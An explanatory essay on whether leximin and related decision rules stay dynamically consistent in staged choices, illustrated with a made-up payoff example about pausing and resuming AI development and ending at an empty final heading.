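# Dynamic consistency of leximin in staged decisions about pausing and resuming AI

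## What are leximin, a staged decision and dynamic consistency?

Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser knows what might happen but has no probabilities for it. The rule ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. If two options have equally bad worst outcomes, the chooser compares their second-worst outcomes, then their third-worst, and so on until one option is better. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

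Leximin puts the worst case first, so it has an obvious application to a pause on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a halt to developing more capable AI systems while researchers find out whether they can make such systems safe. Someone has to decide whether to start the pause, and someone has to decide later, with new evidence, whether to end it. A planner who uses leximin can plan the whole sequence at the start. Dynamic consistency means that the planner will still judge that plan best when the time comes to carry out its later steps.

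### States and complete ignorance

A state is one way the world might be, complete in every respect that matters to the decision. The planner lists the states, and exactly one is actual. The example used from here on has four states, one for each combination of answers to two questions. The first is whether alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, turns out to be easy or hard. The second is whether a pause holds or a rival country or company breaks it.

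| | Easy, holds | Easy, broken | Hard, holds | Hard, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then resume | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then extend | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Zero stands for catastrophe. If alignment is hard, building AI ends in catastrophe, whether now or after a pause. If alignment is easy, pausing and then restarting causes some delay, and the outcome is worse still if a rival has used the time to get ahead. Extending the pause wastes time if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, extending the pause averts catastrophe only if the pause holds.

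The planner's choice does not affect which state is actual. "Broken" therefore means that a rival would break a pause if there were one, which can be true even if the planner never pauses. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011), which studies staged decisions without probabilities, makes the same assumption and calls it act-state independence. The assumption simplifies real pauses, where better enforcement might deter a rival.

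The numbers are made up and show only order, so 8 is better than 6 but the size of the gap means nothing. This suits the problem because the usual way to give such gaps a meaning is to ask which gambles a person would accept at which odds, and the planner here has no odds. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, found it "a bit odd" to build a theory without probabilities on preferences that obey probabilistic axioms, and characterised leximin without those axioms.

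Complete ignorance here means that all four columns are possible and the planner has no probabilities for them. Treating them as equally likely would be assigning probabilities. Maskin requires the list of states to be exhaustive, but remarks that nature can be described in many ways, so many different lists could fit the same world. For instance, a planner could split "hard" into several kinds of hard. Some writers use "complete ignorance" for something more severe. In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis use it to mean that the chooser knows only the set of consequences each action might have and cannot list any states. Leximin as used here needs the list of states because it counts one outcome per state.

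### The decision tree and its plans

A decision tree shows the timing that the table above leaves out. It is a diagram that starts from the first choice and branches at every later choice and every arrival of information. In the example, the planner first chooses between building and pausing. Building ends the planner's choices. After a pause, the planner receives a report that reads either "easy" or "hard", and then either resumes building or extends the pause. The report is always correct about alignment and contains nothing about the rival.

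Hammond (2022) gives the exact version in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. Each point in the tree has a set of states that are still possible there. A choice does not change that set, because the planner learns nothing about the world by choosing. New information splits the set into parts that do not overlap. So the pausing planner starts with four possible states, has two after the report (the two "easy" ones or the two "hard" ones), and has one at the end, when it is clear whether the pause would hold.

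A plan specifies what to do at each later decision point, for each piece of information that might arrive. Huntley and Troffaes illustrate this with a walker in the Lake District who can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, the walk is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The newspaper costs 1. "Buy the paper, take the waterproof if it forecasts rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a single plan, although it contains an "if". In the pause example, pausing is like buying the newspaper. The planner gives something up to get information, which is worth having only if it affects what the planner does next.

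There are five plans. Restarting after a "hard" report counts as abandoning the pause, because the condition for resuming has not come about.

| Plan | Outcomes in the four states | Sorted from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 9, 9 |
| Pause; resume if easy, abandon if hard | 8, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 8 |
| Pause; resume if easy, extend if hard | 8, 6, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 6, 8 |
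| Pause; extend if easy, abandon if hard | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 5 |
| Pause; extend either way | 5, 1, 5, 0 | 0, 1, 5, 5 |

### Maximin and leximin

The outcomes of option a across the n states, sorted from worst to best, are a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, and those of option b are b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ. Maximin ranks a above b when a₁ > b₁, and ranks them equal when a₁ = b₁. Leximin, as defined in Gray's *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*, ranks a above b when a_q > b_q at some position q and a_p = b_p at every earlier position p. Two options tie under leximin only if their sorted lists are identical.

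Every plan in the table has a worst outcome of 0, because catastrophe follows whatever the planner does if alignment is hard and a rival would break the pause. Maximin therefore ranks all five plans equally, and a planner who relied on it would have no basis for deciding whether to pause.

Maximin ranks "resume if easy, extend if hard" and "resume if easy, abandon if hard" equally, even though there is no reason to prefer the second plan. The two plans have the same outcomes in three states, and in the fourth (hard, holds) extending gives 5 and abandoning gives 0. Maskin lists a requirement called "admissibility", under which a rule never selects an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Leximin meets this requirement, but maximin fails it because it allows either plan to be chosen.

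Leximin breaks the tie at the second position, where the plan "pause, resume if easy, extend if hard" has a 5, extending either way has a 1, and the other three plans have a 0. The conditional plan therefore wins, with sorted outcomes 0, 5, 6, 8. Building now comes third. Its two 9s are the best outcomes in the example, but they are in the third and fourth positions, and the second position already places it below the top two plans. It would still come third however good those two outcomes were. The main objection to leximin is that this is unreasonable, and that objection has nothing to do with staging.

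What speaks for the rule is that a short list of conditions leads to it. Maskin proved that, provided there are infinitely many grades of outcome, leximin is the only rule that does all of the following:

- it puts the options in a single consistent ranking;
- it satisfies admissibility;
- it gives the same answer when someone relabels the states;
- it uses only the order of the outcomes;
- it gives the same answer when someone adds states in which all options do equally well;
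- it does not always favour the option with the best possible outcome.

The condition about states where all options agree also keeps a leximin planner to a plan, as long as the list of states stays fixed.

### Backward induction

So far the planner has chosen among whole plans in advance. Backward induction is the other way to solve a tree. The planner starts with the last choices, works out what would be best at each, and then moves back one step, treating the later choices as settled.

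The example has two last choices. After an "easy" report, only the two easy states remain. Resuming gives 8 and 6, and extending gives 5 and 1. The planner resumes because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 1. After a "hard" report, abandoning gives 0 and 0, and extending gives 5 and 0. The worst outcomes tie at 0, so the planner compares the next worst, 0 and 5, and extends. Given these later choices, pausing at the first choice leads to 8, 6, 5 and 0, while building now gives 9, 9, 0 and 0. The worst outcomes again tie at 0, and the planner pauses because the next worst is 5 rather than 0. This is the same plan as before.

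Fargier and Guillaume (2018), in *Sequential decision making under uncertainty*, note that some rules let the planner carry back a single value for each branch instead of the list of outcomes behind it. A maximin planner can do this, since the worst outcome of a tree is the lowest of its branches' worst outcomes. A leximin planner needs the full list, because outcomes other than the worst can decide the choice. In this example, the worst outcome after a "hard" report is 0, but the choice depends on whether there is also a 5.

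### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

The two methods agreed in the example, but they disagree when the planner, on reaching a later decision point, ranks the options there differently from the way the plan did. Fargier and Guillaume define dynamic consistency as the requirement that, when a planner reaches a decision point by following a best plan, the best decision there is the one the plan prescribed. Huntley and Troffaes state a closely related requirement in terms of the decision tree. If the planner solves the part of the tree that starts at the later decision point as a separate problem, the answer should match what the plan for the full tree prescribes for that part.

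Some natural rules are not dynamically consistent. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. Fargier and Guillaume describe a decision tree where the planner puts a weight of 0.9 on the best outcome. At the start, a plan that goes "up" at a certain later choice scores 0.904 and the same plan with "down" scores 0.9, so the planner intends to go up. On reaching that choice, the planner scores "up" at 0.684 and "down" at 0.864, and now prefers to go down, though nothing unexpected has happened. At the start, both plans had the same best case, which lay on another branch, so the better worst case of "up" gave it the higher score. Once chance has ruled out that branch, its outcome no longer counts, and "down" scores higher because its best remaining outcome is better.

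Decision theorists use "consequentialism" for the assumption that the planner makes each later choice by looking only at what can still happen from there. This is narrower than its meaning in ethics, where the word names a family of moral theories. After a "hard" report, a consequentialist planner compares 0, 0 with 5, 0. The planner ignores the 9s that were available from building at once, the 8 and the 6 that an "easy" report would have made available, and the effort already spent on the pause.

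Consistency would be easy without consequentialism. A planner could keep ranking whole plans from the standpoint of the first day, including branches that can no longer occur, and would never find a reason to depart from the plan. It is harder to consider only the future at every point and still follow the original plan. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, describes a well-known argument that only planners who maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are, can do both. Hill disputes this argument, but it raises the question of whether a leximin planner can do both. For an expected-utility planner, as Siniscalchi (2011) explains, consistency follows from the standard way of updating probabilities on new information. A leximin planner has no probabilities to update, so any guarantee of consistency must have another basis.

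### Three ways of changing course

A government that halts AI development and restarts it two years later has changed its actions, but whether it has been dynamically inconsistent depends on its plan. It might have done any of three quite different things.

The government might have followed its plan, which was to resume development if the report read "easy". The report did read "easy", so development restarts. This isn't a U-turn, though critics may call it one, because the government is acting on new information in exactly the way it planned to.

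The government might have reversed the plan although nothing unforeseen happened. The report reads "hard", one of the two readings the plan provided for. The plan prescribed extending, but the government now judges it better to restart. Of the three cases, only this one is dynamic inconsistency. The cause may be the decision rule itself, as with Hurwicz, or a change in what the chooser wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the old example of Ulysses. Before sailing past the sirens, he wants to hear them and go home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A reversal is still inconsistent when the chooser foresees it, but the chooser can then take precautions, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast.

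The government might instead have reacted to something the tree left out. Suppose the report finds that alignment is easy for one type of system and hard for another, and nobody had provided for that finding. The plan has no instruction for this case, so the government cannot be reversing one, whatever it does next. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, calls a tree that grows in this unpredictable way "enlivened". In one example, a village considers deepening its well. The planners discover only after adding up the costs and benefits that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages, which raises a new choice of whether to pay for a groundwater survey. Hammond recommends a cycle for such cases, in which the planner, after each decision, cuts the tree down to what is still possible, adds what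 has come to light, and chooses again in the richer tree. A planner who does this may well drop the old plan without being inconsistent.

Whether a planner has reversed a plan or reacted to something it left out depends on the decision tree the planner had in mind, which outsiders can get wrong. Hill argues that the test of consistency applies only to the contingencies the planner envisaged. In Hill's example, an investor is considering a start-up whose only drug is in trials. An analyst draws a tree in which the company will announce either that the drug performs badly or that it does not. But the investor may have thought that the company might publish full results or say nothing. If so, the investor's first choice was never a plan for hearing "not bad" alone, and comparing it with a later choice made after that announcement does not show any inconsistency.

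For a pause, this suggests writing down the decision tree. If the plan lists the possible reports and the response to each, anyone can check later whether a restart was part of it. If it doesn't, a government that lost patience can say that circumstances have changed, and nobody can show otherwise. Hammond makes a related theoretical point that if we look only at what someone does at each decision point, and never at what they had intended, dynamic consistency holds by construction, because there is no earlier intention for their choices to contradict.

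Planners can also suspect that their list is incomplete without being able to name what is missing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls awareness of unawareness. They can partly provide for this with an instruction such as "if the report fits neither description, extend for six months and draw up a new plan". Restarting in the first of those months would then be a reversal, because it would break that instruction.

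### Why consistency matters for a long pause

Philosophers who study choice over time start from the observation that a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each seemed sensible when it was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever a contribution is due, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. A pause that lasts for years has the same structure. Its costs start early and continue throughout, its benefit comes late if at all, and the people who must decide whether to extend it may not be those who started it.

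The example shows how a reversal would make outcomes worse. If the planner pauses and then restarts regardless of the report, the outcomes are 8, 6, 0, 0. Building at once would have given 9, 9, 0, 0, which is better in both easy states and no worse in the hard ones. So even without leximin, a pause that the planner will abandon on bad news is worse than no pause.

The opposite failure, extending the pause even after good news, is less clear-cut. Its outcomes are 5, 1, 5 and 0. This too is a waste, because the plan to resume if easy and extend if hard does better in both easy states and equally well in the others. But leximin still ranks the endless pause above building now, because its second-worst outcome is 1, compared with 0 for building now. A leximin planner who doubts that anyone will keep to the plan would therefore have reason to call off the pause if the likely failure is an early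 restart, but not if it is an endless pause.

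## Does a planner who looks only at the worst case keep to a plan?

Under maximin, there is always at least one best plan whose later steps will still be best when the planner reaches them. But maximin often ranks several plans as equally good, and a planner who picks the wrong one will later want to drop it. Leximin is maximin with the ties broken, so it matters exactly how those ties affect whether a planner keeps to a plan.

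### Why backward induction finds a maximin-best plan

The worst outcome of a plan is the lowest of its branches' worst outcomes. For the plan "resume if easy, extend if hard", this gives:

min(8, 6, 5, 0) = min(min(8, 6), min(5, 0)) = min(6, 0) = 0

Improving the worst outcome on one branch can never lower the worst outcome of the whole plan. Fargier and Guillaume call the general property weak monotonicity. A rule has this property if, whenever it ranks one list of outcomes at least as high as another, it still does so after the same outcomes are added to both. They show that backward induction finds a best plan under any such rule.

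A maximin planner can always find a plan that they never have a reason to leave. They can start with any plan whose worst outcome is as high as possible and, at each of its last decision points, replace the planned choice with the one that has the highest worst outcome there. This doesn't lower the worst outcome of any branch, so it doesn't lower the plan's worst outcome either. Repeating the step at each earlier decision point, back to the first, produces a plan that is maximin-best at the start and at every later point.

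This proof assumes that the planner knows nothing about the probabilities. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) point out in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* that backward induction may miss all the best plans if the planner instead has a set of probability assignments and applies maximin to expected values.

### The drowning effect

If the state "hard, broken" were impossible, the worst outcome would be 5 for "resume if easy, extend if hard", 1 for extending either way, and 0 for the other three plans. A planner using maximin would choose the conditional plan and still agree with it after either report.

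With the fourth state back in the list, every plan has a worst outcome of 0, so maximin allows all five. Suppose the planner picks "extend either way" and the report reads "easy". Resuming now guarantees 6 and extending guarantees only 1, so the planner resumes. The planner has reversed the plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened, because the 0 that made the plans tie lay on the "hard" branch, which the report has ruled out.

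In *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016) study trees whose branches carry grades of possibility instead of probabilities. They find that a rule based on minimums can rank one course of action above another on a branch, yet rank the two equally once the same second branch is attached to both. They call this the drowning effect and remedy it by comparing the remaining outcomes as leximin does.

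The same thing happens with costs, where the worst case is the highest cost. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) gives an example in which a planner must buy one or two units after learning the price, which is either 1 or 4. One policy is to buy one unit at either price, and another is to buy two units at the low price and one at the high price. Both cost at most 4, so the worst-case rule accepts both. But if the price turns out to be 1, the second policy costs 2 when the planner could have spent 1.

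Shapiro and Ugurlu also note that the problem cannot arise when there is only one best plan. For maximin, this is because a planner who could do better by switching at some later point could build that switch into the original plan. The revised plan's worst case would be at least as good as the original's, so the original would not be the only best plan.

A planner who judges an AI pause only by its worst case may have no single best plan. If there is even one possible state in which catastrophe follows whatever the planner does, all plans have the same worst case and therefore tie. Engineers meet a milder version of this problem in robust optimisation, the design of plans that hold up under the worst data within some range. According to *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020), most solution methods for two-stage problems look only at the worst case,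 and may return a plan even when another does at least as well in every case and better in some. In the paper's facility location test problem, avoiding such plans could significantly improve results outside the worst case.

Whether maximin is dynamically consistent depends on how strict the definition is. Fargier and Guillaume require only that some best plan remain best throughout, and maximin meets this requirement. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, require that every best plan remain best throughout. Maximin fails this test in the pause example, and Lim and Park show that worst-case rules for statistical data can fail it too.

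### What the drift can cost

A maximin planner who departs from a plan in this way never ends up below the worst case foreseen at the start. Suppose the original plan guaranteed at least w. At a later decision point, the rest of the plan still guarantees at least w, because the states that remain possible were all among the original ones. The planner switches only to a plan with a higher guarantee. The same reasoning applies to any further switch, so the outcome cannot fall below w.

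In the example the drift is an improvement, because resuming after an "easy" report is better in both easy states.

But the planner is guaranteed only an outcome at least as good as w, and here w is catastrophe. Suppose the planner starts with the sensible plan, "resume if easy, extend if hard", and receives a "hard" report. Maximin ranks extending and abandoning the pause equally, so the planner may abandon it without breaking the rule or the guarantee. The pause would then end on bad news, which is worse than not pausing at all.

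### Why the Hurwicz rule does worse

Under maximin, a shared bad branch can turn a preference into a tie, but cannot turn it round. Under the Hurwicz rule, a shared branch can do that as well. The rule scores an option as

H = (1 − α) × worst outcome + α × best outcome,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the best outcome. In Fargier and Guillaume's tree, where α is 0.9, the planner intends to go "up" at a late choice and on arrival prefers "down". The table adds the worst and best outcomes behind the scores. The best outcomes in the last two rows follow from the scores.

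| | Worst | Best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, plan with "up" | 0.04 | 1 | 0.904 |
| At the start, plan with "down" | 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| On arrival, "up" | 0.04 | about 0.76 | 0.684 |
| On arrival, "down" | 0 | 0.96 | 0.864 |

The value of 1 is on another branch, and as long as it is possible, the difference between 0.76 and 0.96 doesn't affect the scores. Backward induction doesn't remove the conflict, because it selects "down" at the late choice and returns the plan worth 0.9, which is not the best plan. Fargier and Guillaume conclude that someone who uses the Hurwicz rule would have to choose a plan at the start and never deviate from it, which many writers consider unreasonable.

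### Giang's theorem

The Hurwicz criterion is meant as a compromise between maximin, which many people find too pessimistic, and maximax, which looks only at the best outcome. In *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, Giang (2012) worked out which compromises stay consistent when a decision is made in stages. Giang uses "vacuous belief" to mean complete ignorance, treated as a state of belief that new information can update like any other.

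Giang considers rules that give each option a score between 0 and 1, the scale on which the outcomes themselves lie. The score is the sure outcome that the planner would regard as equally good. The rule must meet five conditions:

- a sure outcome has itself as its score;
- the score depends only on the worst and best outcomes;
- improving either of these never lowers the score;
- small changes in either of these never make the score jump (continuity);
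- the planner can fold the tree back, which means replacing each branch by its score and then scoring the result, and get the same answer as from scoring all the outcomes at once.

The theorem is that a rule meets all five conditions if and only if there is a fixed threshold a, between 0 and 1, such that the score of an option is

- its best outcome, if that is at or below a;
- a itself, if the worst outcome is at or below a and the best is at or above it;
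- its worst outcome, if that is at or above a.

The score is the worst outcome when a = 0, which is maximin, and the best outcome when a = 1, which is maximax.

Most of the proof relies on splitting an option's states into two branches. Let a be the score of an option whose worst outcome is 0 and whose best is 1. We split its states so that one branch contains only 0s and the other contains both 0s and 1s. The branches score 0 and a, and folding back must return the original score, so an option with extremes 0 and a also scores a. Splitting off some of the 1s instead shows that an option with extremes a and 1 scores a too. Any option with one extreme on each side of a lies between these two, so it also scores a. Continuity then covers options whose outcomes all lie on one side of a.

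The same split shows why Hurwicz fails. An option with extremes 0 and 1 has a Hurwicz score of α. After the split, the branches score 0 and α, and folding back gives α × α. With α = 0.9, that is 0.81 instead of 0.9. The two scores are equal only if α is 0 or 1, when the rule counts only the worst outcome or only the best.

The compromises that survive do not distinguish well between plans. With a threshold of 3 on the scale of the pause example, all five plans score 3 because each has outcomes on both sides of 3, so the planner again faces a five-way tie. The threshold does help with later choices, since after a "hard" report extending scores 3 and abandoning scores 0.

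The theorem depends heavily on continuity. Fargier and Guillaume propose a rule that scores an option by its worst outcome if that outcome falls below a threshold, and by its best outcome otherwise. A planner can apply this rule by folding back the decision tree, but it isn't on Giang's list because the score jumps when the worst outcome reaches the threshold.

Leximin isn't on the list either, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. First, leximin depends on more than the worst and best outcomes. It ranks 0, 5, 6, 8 above 0, 0, 6, 8, although both lists have the same worst and best. Second, it is not continuous. If one option gives ε in both of two states, and another gives 0 in one state and 9 in the other, leximin ranks the first option higher for any ε above 0, however small, but ranks the second higher when ε is 0. Giang's result therefore rules out Hurwicz but leaves open whether a leximin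 planner keeps to a plan.

### Backward induction and subtree perfectness

Huntley and Troffaes distinguish two properties. Backward induction "works", in their sense, if it returns exactly the plans that the rule would pick by comparing whole plans. What they call subtree perfectness is a stronger condition. It requires that, at any decision point a best plan can reach, the best plans contain exactly the continuations that the planner would pick if planning afresh from that point.

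They prove that subtree perfectness guarantees that backward induction works, but that the converse is false. Their counterexample is a rule that rejects an option only if another is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Suppose, with made-up numbers for two states, that a planner can take (5, 4) now or go on to a choice between (4, 3) and (1, 6). Comparing whole plans, the rule rejects (4, 3), because (5, 4) is better in both states. It keeps the other two, since each is better than the other in one state. Backward induction gives the same answer. But once a planner has gone on, intending to take (1, 6), (5, 4) is no longer available, so the rule permits (4, 3), even though it is worse in both states than the option the planner gave up.

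Backward induction works only if a choice that the rule rejects on one branch stays rejected when the same outcomes from another branch are added to every option. Maximin violates this condition because of drowning. It rejects extending after an "easy" report, but accepts plans that include extending there once the 0 from the "hard" branch is added. Maximin accepts all five plans when it compares them whole, while backward induction returns only building now and the two plans that resume after an "easy" report.

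A maximin planner can therefore avoid the drift by solving the tree backwards and choosing from those three. This rules out the plans that prolong the pause after good news, but not the plan that abandons the pause after bad news. On the "hard" branch the 0 is still unavoidable, so maximin still ranks abandoning and extending equally.

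## Why does leximin keep to its plan when the list of states stays fixed?

After a "hard" report, maximin leaves a tie, but leximin prefers extending the pause, as the initial plan prescribes. Leximin agrees with its initial plan whatever the numbers, in every decision tree where new information only rules states out, because it works by counting states.

### Leximin as a counting rule

To compare two plans under leximin, a planner can count how many states lead to each level of outcome under each plan, then find the lowest level at which the counts differ. The plan with fewer states at that level is better. This method doesn't require sorting any outcomes.

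Comparing sorted lists gives the same answer as comparing counts level by level. Suppose two plans have equal counts at every level below 5, but one has fewer 5s. At the first position where their sorted lists differ, the plan with fewer 5s has a better outcome, while the other still has a 5. Frisch, Hnich and colleagues (2009), in *Filtering Algorithms for the Multiset Ordering Constraint*, prove this equivalence for the mirror image of leximin, which starts from the highest values.

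In the pause example, the counts after each report are as follows.

| Number of states at level | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "easy": resume | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After "easy": extend | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After "hard": extend | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After "hard": abandon | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding an "easy" row to a "hard" row gives the counts for a whole plan. For levels 0 to 4, the counts are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 for "resume if easy, extend if hard" and 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 for "extend either way". Both plans have one state at level 0. The first plan has no states at level 1 and the second has one, so the first is better under leximin.

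### The proof

Let N_a(v) be the number of states in which plan a leads to outcome v. Leximin compares plans a and b at the lowest v where N_a(v) − N_b(v) is not zero. A state in which both plans lead to the same outcome v adds 1 to both N_a(v) and N_b(v), so it doesn't change the difference. The ranking of two plans therefore depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. It would stay the same if the shared outcomes were better, worse or missing.

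Suppose plan P is best at the start, and the planner follows it to a later decision point where only the states in some set B are still possible. Suppose also that the planner now ranks a different continuation above the planned one. Let Q be the plan that switches to this continuation here but follows P everywhere else. P and Q have the same outcomes in every state outside B, so those states don't affect how the two plans rank, and comparing P with Q at the start gives the same result as comparing the two continuations in B. Q would then have ranked above P at the start, which contradicts the assumption that P was best, so the planner never has a reason to switch.

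Likewise, if another continuation is exactly as good as the planned one in B, the plan containing it was exactly as good at the start. Every best plan therefore stays best at every point it can reach, so leximin passes Lim and Park's strict test, which maximin fails. At each of these points, the best plans also contain all the best continuations and no others, so leximin is subtree perfect.

Both branches of the example show this. After an "easy" report, resuming and extending first differ at level 1, where resuming has no states and extending has one. Adding any given "hard" row to both raises their counts equally at each level, so the lowest difference is still at level 1 and still favours resuming. After a "hard" report, extending has one state at level 0 and abandoning has two. Neither "easy" row has any states at level 0, so the counts for the whole plans are also one and two. The unavoidable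 0 that created the ties under maximin is in both counts, so it cancels out.

The proof requires that Q was available at the start, which it was, because a plan can give a separate instruction for each report. It also requires the planner to count the same states, with the same outcomes, on both occasions. A report that only rules out states leaves the others unchanged. But if a report led the planner to split a remaining state in two, the planner would count two states where it had earlier counted one, and the proof would no longer apply.

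Huntley and Troffaes prove a general theorem that assumes neither probabilities nor numerical outcomes. A rule is subtree perfect if and only if it meets three conditions:

- it treats options alike if they have the same outcomes in all the states that are still possible;
- it puts all options in a single ranking, with ties allowed;
- its choice stays the same when every option receives the same outcomes in some further states.

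Leximin meets all three conditions. Maximin fails the last. Another rule rejects an option only if some other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. That rule fails the second condition because it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

### The sure-thing principle

The idea behind the last condition is older than the theorem. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) quotes a story that the statistician Leonard Savage told in 1954. A businessman is wondering whether to buy a property shortly before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy, although he doesn't know who will win.

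Savage left this principle informal and used it to motivate exact axioms. Most decision theorists now use the name "sure-thing principle" for one of them, which Savage labelled P2. Let fEh be the option that has the outcomes of f in the states in E and the outcomes of h in all other states. P2 requires that, for any f, g, h, h′ and E,

fEh is at least as good as gEh if and only if fEh′ is at least as good as gEh′.

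Under P2, the outcomes that two options share do not affect how they rank. Leximin satisfies P2 because shared outcomes cancel in the counts, and maximin violates it because of the drowning effect.

Baccelli and Hartmann show that P2 is equivalent to the businessman's case-by-case reasoning. The pause example illustrates one direction of the proof. We start with the worst of the five plans, "extend if easy, abandon if hard", and change one instruction at a time. Resuming is better than extending in the "easy" case, so by P2 changing that instruction improves the plan. Extending is better than abandoning in the "hard" case, so changing that instruction improves the plan again. The resulting plan, "resume if easy, extend if hard", is therefore better than the original.

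*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) defines dynamic consistency in almost the same terms. If a planner will prefer one plan to another whatever the evidence turns out to be, the planner should prefer it before seeing any evidence. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) starts from planners who are dynamically inconsistent because they violate the sure-thing principle. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* instead examines how far the principle follows from assumptions about behaviour in decision trees, including dynamic consistency.

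According to Baccelli and Hartmann, P2 is widely regarded as the most contentious requirement of rationality specific to uncertainty, and most alternatives to expected utility weaken it. Someone who rejects P2 will not see satisfying it as an advantage of leximin, but will need another way to keep later choices consistent with plans.

### The same property in Maskin's theorem

Under the corresponding condition, which Maskin calls "independence of non-discriminating states", adding states in which all options do equally well does not change the choice. Maskin describes this as in effect the "strong separability" axiom of the economist Gérard Debreu. It suits staged decisions particularly well because it relates choices over a shorter list of states to choices over a longer one. The planner starts with four states and has two left after a "hard" report.

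The other five conditions in Maskin's characterisation of leximin are not enough without this one. One rule that meets all five compares worst outcomes first, then best outcomes, and uses leximin only if both are equal. But a planner who uses this rule can reverse a plan. In this made-up example, a report may rule out the fourth state, in which both options give 9.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
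|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Option b | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

At the start, a and b have the same worst outcome, 1, and the same best outcome, 9, so the rule applies leximin and chooses b, whose second-worst outcome is 5, compared with 2 for a. Once the report has ruled out state 4, the best outcome is 9 for a and 5 for b, so the rule chooses a. Independence of non-discriminating states excludes this rule, because removing state 4, in which the options do equally well, changes the choice.

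Maskin proves the theorem by treating each state as a person and each outcome as that person's welfare. The condition then becomes one that economists use for social choices, under which people who are indifferent between the alternatives have no influence on which one society chooses. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had already shown that a similar set of conditions in that setting leaves only leximin and leximax. Leximax compares the best outcomes first, then the second-best, and so on. It counts states too, so it is just as consistent over time. Maskin's last condition excludes leximax by requiring that the planner doesn't always favour the option with the best possible outcome.

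The theorem assumes infinitely many grades of outcome, and it fails with only three. If the grades are bad, middling and good, a planner could score them 0, 0.6 and 1 and add up the scores. This rule meets all six conditions, but it ranks one bad and two good outcomes (total 2) above three middling ones (total 1.8). Leximin ranks them the other way round. Maskin shows that a further condition, about duplicated states, can replace the assumption of infinitely many grades.

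### Leximin as expected utility

Adding up scores can also reproduce leximin exactly, provided that there are finitely many levels of outcome and the scores are steep enough. Suppose there are n states. We rank the levels of outcome from the bottom, starting with r = 0 for the worst, and give the level with rank r the utility

u(r) = −(n + 1)^(−r).

With four states, the utilities of the outcomes 0, 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9 are −1, −0.2, −0.04, −0.008, −0.0016 and −0.00032. The table gives each plan's total utility.

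| Plan | Two "easy" states | Two "hard" states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause; resume if easy, extend if hard | −0.0096 | −1.04 | −1.0496 |
| Pause; extend either way | −0.24 | −1.04 | −1.28 |
| Build now | −0.00064 | −2 | −2.00064 |
| Pause; resume if easy, abandon if hard | −0.0096 | −2 | −2.0096 |
| Pause; extend if easy, abandon if hard | −0.24 | −2 | −2.24 |

This is the leximin ranking. Dividing each total by 4 gives the plan's expected utility when every state has probability 1/4 and leaves the order unchanged.

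To see why this always works, suppose that plan a has fewer states than plan b at rank k and the same number at every lower rank. This gives plan a an advantage of at least (n + 1)^(−k). Plan a has at most n states at higher ranks, and each subtracts at most (n + 1)^(−k−1) from its total. Together they subtract at most n/(n + 1) of the advantage, so plan a still has the higher total.

The table gives a second proof of consistency. Each total is the sum of a part for the "easy" states and a part for the "hard" states, so making each part as large as possible makes the total as large as possible. After a report, the two remaining states still have equal weights, as they would if the planner had started with probabilities of 1/4 and updated them in the standard way. With finitely many levels of outcome, a leximin planner makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility. This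 case is therefore not a counterexample to the argument, which Hill disputes, that only planners who maximise expected utility can be both consistent and consequentialist.

The equivalence fails when there are two or more states and outcomes can take any value on a continuous scale, because no numerical score then reproduces leximin. Even with finitely many levels, the numbers soon become unwieldy. Frisch and colleagues, who use powers of n for the same purpose, warn that the method is feasible only for short lists and few levels. With 20 states and 11 levels of outcome, the utility of the worst level under the formula above is about 17 trillion times that of the best. The counting proof doesn't use numerical scores, so it holds in all these cases.

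### What the equal weights imply

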